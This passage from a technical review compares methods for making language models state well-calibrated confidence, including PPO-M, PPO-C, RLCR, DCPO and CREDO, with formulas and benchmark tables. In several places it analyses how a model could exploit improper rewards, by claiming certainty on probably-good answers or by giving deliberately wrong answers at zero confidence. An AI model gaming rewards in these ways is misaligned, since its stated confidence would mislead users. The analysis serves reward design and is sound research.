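One temperature works everywhere only if a given difference in logits implies the same accuracy on every task. The three evaluations on which Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of 2.5 must have nearly met this condition. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, argue that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another. They instead fine-tune the model on questions with known answers, while a second objective spreads its probability more evenly on other questions. They report good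 calibration, with the clearest advantage outside the training domain. But they deliberately chose four preference-tuned models with poor calibration. Spreading probability helps only if a model is overconfident, and it could harm an underconfident one.

### Repairing preference fine-tuning

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, which showed that reward models favour high confidence scores whether or not an answer is good, also tested two ways to correct this in RLHF. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. The researchers attach a high and a low confidence score to both the chosen answer *y*_c and the rejected answer *y*_r, then minimise

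$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,\text{high})-R(y_c,\text{low})\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,\text{low})-R(y_r,\text{high})\bigr),$$

where *R* is the reward and *σ*(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^−*u*). The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones.

The second method, PPO-C, keeps the reward model but changes how training uses its scores. It removes the confidence statement, scores the rest of the answer as *r̂*, and compares this with a running average *r̄* of recent scores. If *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the language model receives

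$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

When the average score is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 receives a reward of 1.9 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, but only 1.1 if it states 0.1. An answer that scores 0.5 receives more when the stated confidence is low, with a reward of 0.9 at a confidence of 0.1 and only 0.1 at a confidence of 0.9.

Neither method requires the correct answers. Both lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) and improved discrimination in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with accuracy similar to ordinary PPO's. On school mathematics, PPO-M lowered Llama's ECE by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. Most of the error remained either way, since the ECE after ordinary PPO was 0.257 with chain of thought and 0.884 without it. The models were trained on general prompts and tested on separate question sets, so the improvement carried over to some extent,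 though the tests didn't directly compare familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The improvement may have been modest because neither reward is a proper scoring rule. Under PPO-C, the reward is linear in *s*, so the best report is always 0 or 1. If good and bad answers score equally far from the average, a model with a 70% chance of a good answer maximizes its expected reward by claiming certainty. The comparisons that PPO-M learns from have the same flaw. Both methods correct the bias towards confidence on bad answers, but they still reward a model for overstating its confidence in answers that are probably good.

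Xiao and colleagues instead repair the finished model, since outsiders often have no access to earlier versions. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning trains it on questions and answers from a particular field with the ordinary next-token loss, which is a proper scoring rule. For models that have already had a lot of this training, they add a second loss term that sorts questions into bins by confidence and pulls the confidence in each bin towards the model's accuracy in that bin. On the four poorly calibrated models they selected, ECE fell from 14–20% to 2.4–6.5%. They report that the models performed at least as well as before.

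They also argue that above a certain threshold, the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach, further gains in accuracy must worsen calibration. Temperature scaling can reduce calibration error without changing any answers, so this threshold can't be a limit on accuracy itself. It more plausibly describes the effect of continued fine-tuning, since a model that fits its training questions too closely becomes too sure of its answers to new ones.

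A repair trained on one field may also work less well in others. Jin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on calibration-aware fine-tuning, report that their newer method outperforms it most clearly outside the training domain.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward used in RLVR. Their model states a confidence *q* after each answer and earns

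$$R = a-(q-a)^2,$$

where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. A right answer given with certainty earns 1 and a wrong one −1. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right, its expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 = p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p) = p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

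For any answer, the best report is therefore *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model still earns the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both terms. Without the correctness term, an honest report on an answer with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing. Damani and colleagues point out that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration can be exploited this way. Even with both terms, if the logarithmic score replaced the squared error, an honest report on an answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn about −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake. The squared error avoids this problem because its penalty can never exceed 1.

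RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain. A guess at a birthday with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model reports 10% confidence, which is more than the 0 for a wrong answer given with zero confidence. Unlike in plain RLVR, the guess comes with an accurate confidence estimate, so users can set their own threshold for acting on it.

The reward also changes how much the model gains from being right. At confidence *q*, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*², a difference of 2*q*. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence and 0.2 at 10%, whereas under RLVR it is always 1. RLCR may therefore give a model less incentive to improve on problems it expects to get wrong, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation could restore some of that incentive.

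Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on the Qwen2.5-7B base model, using a modified version of GRPO. Each of the 20,000 training questions required facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed none, one or both so that the model had to lower its confidence when evidence was missing. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

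| Model | Accuracy, familiar | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

(The base model's poor results are for stated confidence, so they don't contradict the evidence that base models' sampled answers are well calibrated.)

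The RLVR model's accuracy and ECE add up to 100%, so its stated confidence was about 100% on practically every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions and lost less than a point of accuracy. RLCR's prompt also differed, because it asks for an analysis of the uncertainty before the confidence. But the RLVR model's ECE fell only to 0.34 when it wrote the same analysis, and the RLCR model's ECE was still just 0.09 when it skipped the analysis. Since the starting model, data and algorithm were the same, this is strong evidence that most of the overconfidence on familiar tasks comes from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

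The separate classifier in the third row is a second language model, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right. It doesn't affect the answers, so it can't reduce accuracy. Its ECE is close to RLCR's on both kinds of question. But it is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar questions, and running two large models is expensive.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

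Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. If an overconfident model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a training step that makes right answers more likely also tends to raise its average confidence, which calibration requires lowering. The final goals are still compatible, since the best policy under RLCR gives up no accuracy. A model can also lower its stated confidence without changing its answer. But RLCR applies a single reward to the whole response, so a correct solution gets less credit if the confidence stated after it was badly judged.

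Three other teams have rerun RLCR to compare it with their own methods. One of these comparisons is in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The table compares RLCR with rewarding correctness alone, on tasks like those in training.

| Test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only → RLCR |
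|---|---|---|---|
| Two-paragraph questions, Damani and colleagues | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Mathematics, Damani and colleagues | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Mathematics, Ma and colleagues | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.372 → 0.139 |
| Mathematics, Fan and colleagues | 70.6% | 68.2% | 0.199 → 0.159 |
| Programming, Fan and colleagues | 58.1% | 55.3% | 0.182 → 0.075 |
| Mathematics, Wang and colleagues | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.315 → 0.145 |

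ECE fell every time, which is good support for RLCR because the rival teams had no reason to favor it. Accuracy changed by between −2.8 and +1.2 points.

Ma and colleagues report a larger loss of accuracy, about 4 points, but they compare RLCR with a model that didn't have to state its confidence. When they asked that model for its confidence as well, its accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.4%. Most of the loss could therefore come from the request rather than the calibration reward. But the model had never been trained to answer in that format, so this comparison may understate the accuracy lost to the calibration reward.

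The results on individual tests are consistent with the weaker incentive on hard problems. Of the two models that stated their confidence, the one trained with RLCR was more accurate on the three easier test sets but less accurate on the two hardest. On the 2024 AIME competition, it scored 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for the other model. Each of the two hardest sets has only 30 problems, so chance could also explain the pattern.

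RLCR's effect on accuracy may also depend on model size. In single runs by Fan and colleagues, RLCR raised accuracy on mathematics by 3.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.3 points at 4 billion, but lowered it by 3.5 points at 8 billion. Wang and colleagues found a small gain at 8 billion parameters, so this trend may not hold. If it did, it would be a concern for much larger models.

#### Separate rewards

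Ma and colleagues avoid the shared reward with a method called DCPO. One reward, for correctness, affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, and a second reward affects only the confidence. To reduce noise, the confidence target combines whether this answer was right with how many of the model's other attempts at the question were right.

DCPO scored 60.8% on mathematics, slightly above the 60.4% for a model rewarded only for correctness, with an ECE of 0.128. The reruns by Fan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy on mathematics, but their calibration results differ. DCPO's ECE was 0.122 in Wang's tests but 0.217 in Fan's, slightly worse than the 0.199 Fan's tests found for a model rewarded only for correctness.

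DCPO's confidence reward could be part of the problem, because it uses absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. For example, suppose that 70% of a model's attempts are right, it can't tell which ones, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. The model minimizes its average absolute error by always reporting 85%, although the honest report is 70%.

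#### Reading confidence instead of sampling it

When a model writes its confidence as a number, reinforcement learning can reward or penalise that number but can't directly calculate how to improve it. Fan and colleagues instead reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculate

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H-z_L)}},$$

where *z*_H and *z*_L are their logits. Because *c* varies smoothly with the model's parameters, ordinary gradient descent can move it towards the target, as in supervised training. Reinforcement learning still trains the answers. Their method, CREDO, also gives more weight to answers whose outcome was surprising given the model's confidence.

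In one run on mathematics, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 71.7% and 0.174 for training on correctness alone. Without the extra weight on surprising outcomes, accuracy was 72.1%, so most of the accuracy gain came from that weighting. When the researchers kept the two tokens but trained them only through a reward, ECE rose to 0.262. The way reinforcement learning delivers the calibration signal therefore seems to limit calibration, though this result also comes from a single run.

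A simpler alternative did almost as well. Fan and colleagues trained a model only for correctness and added a small predictor of whether each answer was right. The predictor's ECE was 0.106 and its AUROC was 0.902. This result counts against Ma and colleagues' claim that RLVR distorts a model's internal representations too much for a later correction to work. Their classifier did poorly, but it used statistics about the generated tokens, which may have contained too little information.

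#### Teaching a model to use the whole scale

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the confidence levels that a model tries. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B, and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 50%. In a simplified model of training, the push towards a particular confidence level is

$$\pi_i(u_i-J),$$

where *π*ᵢ is the probability of stating that level, *u*ᵢ its expected reward and *J* the average reward. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right but says "95%" in 99 samples out of 100 and "30%" in the other one. Under the Brier score, the push towards "30%" is only about one twenty-fifth of what it would be if the model used the two numbers equally often. Yaldiz and colleagues met a more extreme version of this problem when they found no well-calibrated final tokens for RLVR to favour. Their solution was to adjust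 the probability of that token directly, which they report cut ECE by up to 9 points while keeping RLVR's accuracy.

Wang and colleagues add a supervised training stage, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question, calculate a suitable confidence for each, and choose examples evenly across the confidence scale. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from those with right answers, so it can learn to assign low confidence to wrong answers without learning to reproduce them. With CalibSFT, RLCR's accuracy on mathematics rose from 65.3% to 67.2% and its ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086. Average accuracy across the five reinforcement-learning methods they tried also rose slightly.

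Supervised training before RLCR can reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues used 500 examples to teach a model to analyse its uncertainty, then trained it with RLCR on mathematics. On unfamiliar tasks, it had the best calibration of their models, but its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. They suspect that the extra stage made the model forget some of what it knew.

#### Is better-calibrated confidence worth a less accurate model?

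Someone who acts only on a model's most confident answers may gain more from better confidence estimates than they lose in accuracy. On programming problems, Fan and colleagues found that the most confident half of RLCR's answers were right 80.9% of the time, compared with 79.7% for the model trained only for correctness. When they kept the most confident 80% of answers, RLCR was less accurate, at 60.8% compared with 65.2%. These differences are within the variation between runs, but they show that a lower ECE doesn't guarantee a more useful model. CREDO was more accurate than both models, at 88.5% for the most confident half and 68.6% for the most confident 80%.

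### Does the repair hold on unfamiliar tasks?

Three studies tested models on tasks unlike those used in training. Each table cell gives the ECE on the familiar task, then on the unfamiliar one.

| Trained on → tested on | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-paragraph questions → six other sets, Damani and colleagues | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.03 → 0.21 | – |
| Mathematics → general questions, Wang and colleagues | 0.315 → 0.515 | 0.145 → 0.312 | 0.122 → 0.324 |
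| Mathematics → programming, Fan and colleagues | 0.199 → 0.315 | 0.159 → 0.228 | 0.217 → 0.330 |
| Programming → mathematics, Fan and colleagues | 0.182 → 0.335 | 0.075 → 0.170 | 0.153 → 0.205 |

RLCR was better calibrated than correctness-only training on all four unfamiliar tests, so its benefit extends beyond the training task. But its calibration error was always higher on those tests than on the familiar task, and often at least twice as high. DCPO was better calibrated than correctness-only training on two of its three unfamiliar tests. The exception was the model that Fan and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on programming, which had no advantage on mathematics either. Ma and colleagues tested DCPO only in the domain they had trained it on, so their own results don't show how well its calibration transfers.

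The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that the error grows because confidence falls less than accuracy on harder questions. Accuracy was about 20 points lower on the general questions than on mathematics. Average confidence, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, stayed at about 95% for the model trained only for correctness. It fell from about 80% to 75% with RLCR, and from about 76% to 64% with both RLCR and CalibSFT. The same happened within mathematics, where the RLCR model's accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

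RLCR mostly preserved accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. In three of the four tests, it was about as accurate as correctness-only training or slightly more accurate. In the fourth, models trained on programming solved 51.5% of the mathematics problems with RLCR and 56.4% with correctness-only training.

All these unfamiliar tests use questions that have a correct answer. They don't include impossible requests, altered versions of familiar problems or deliberate attacks, so we don't know whether a model trained this way would lower its confidence on the inputs most likely to make it fail. The experiment with missing paragraphs by Damani and colleagues comes closest, but it used the task the model had trained on. The models are also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. For every method except RLCR and DCPO, the evidence comes mainly from the team that designed it.
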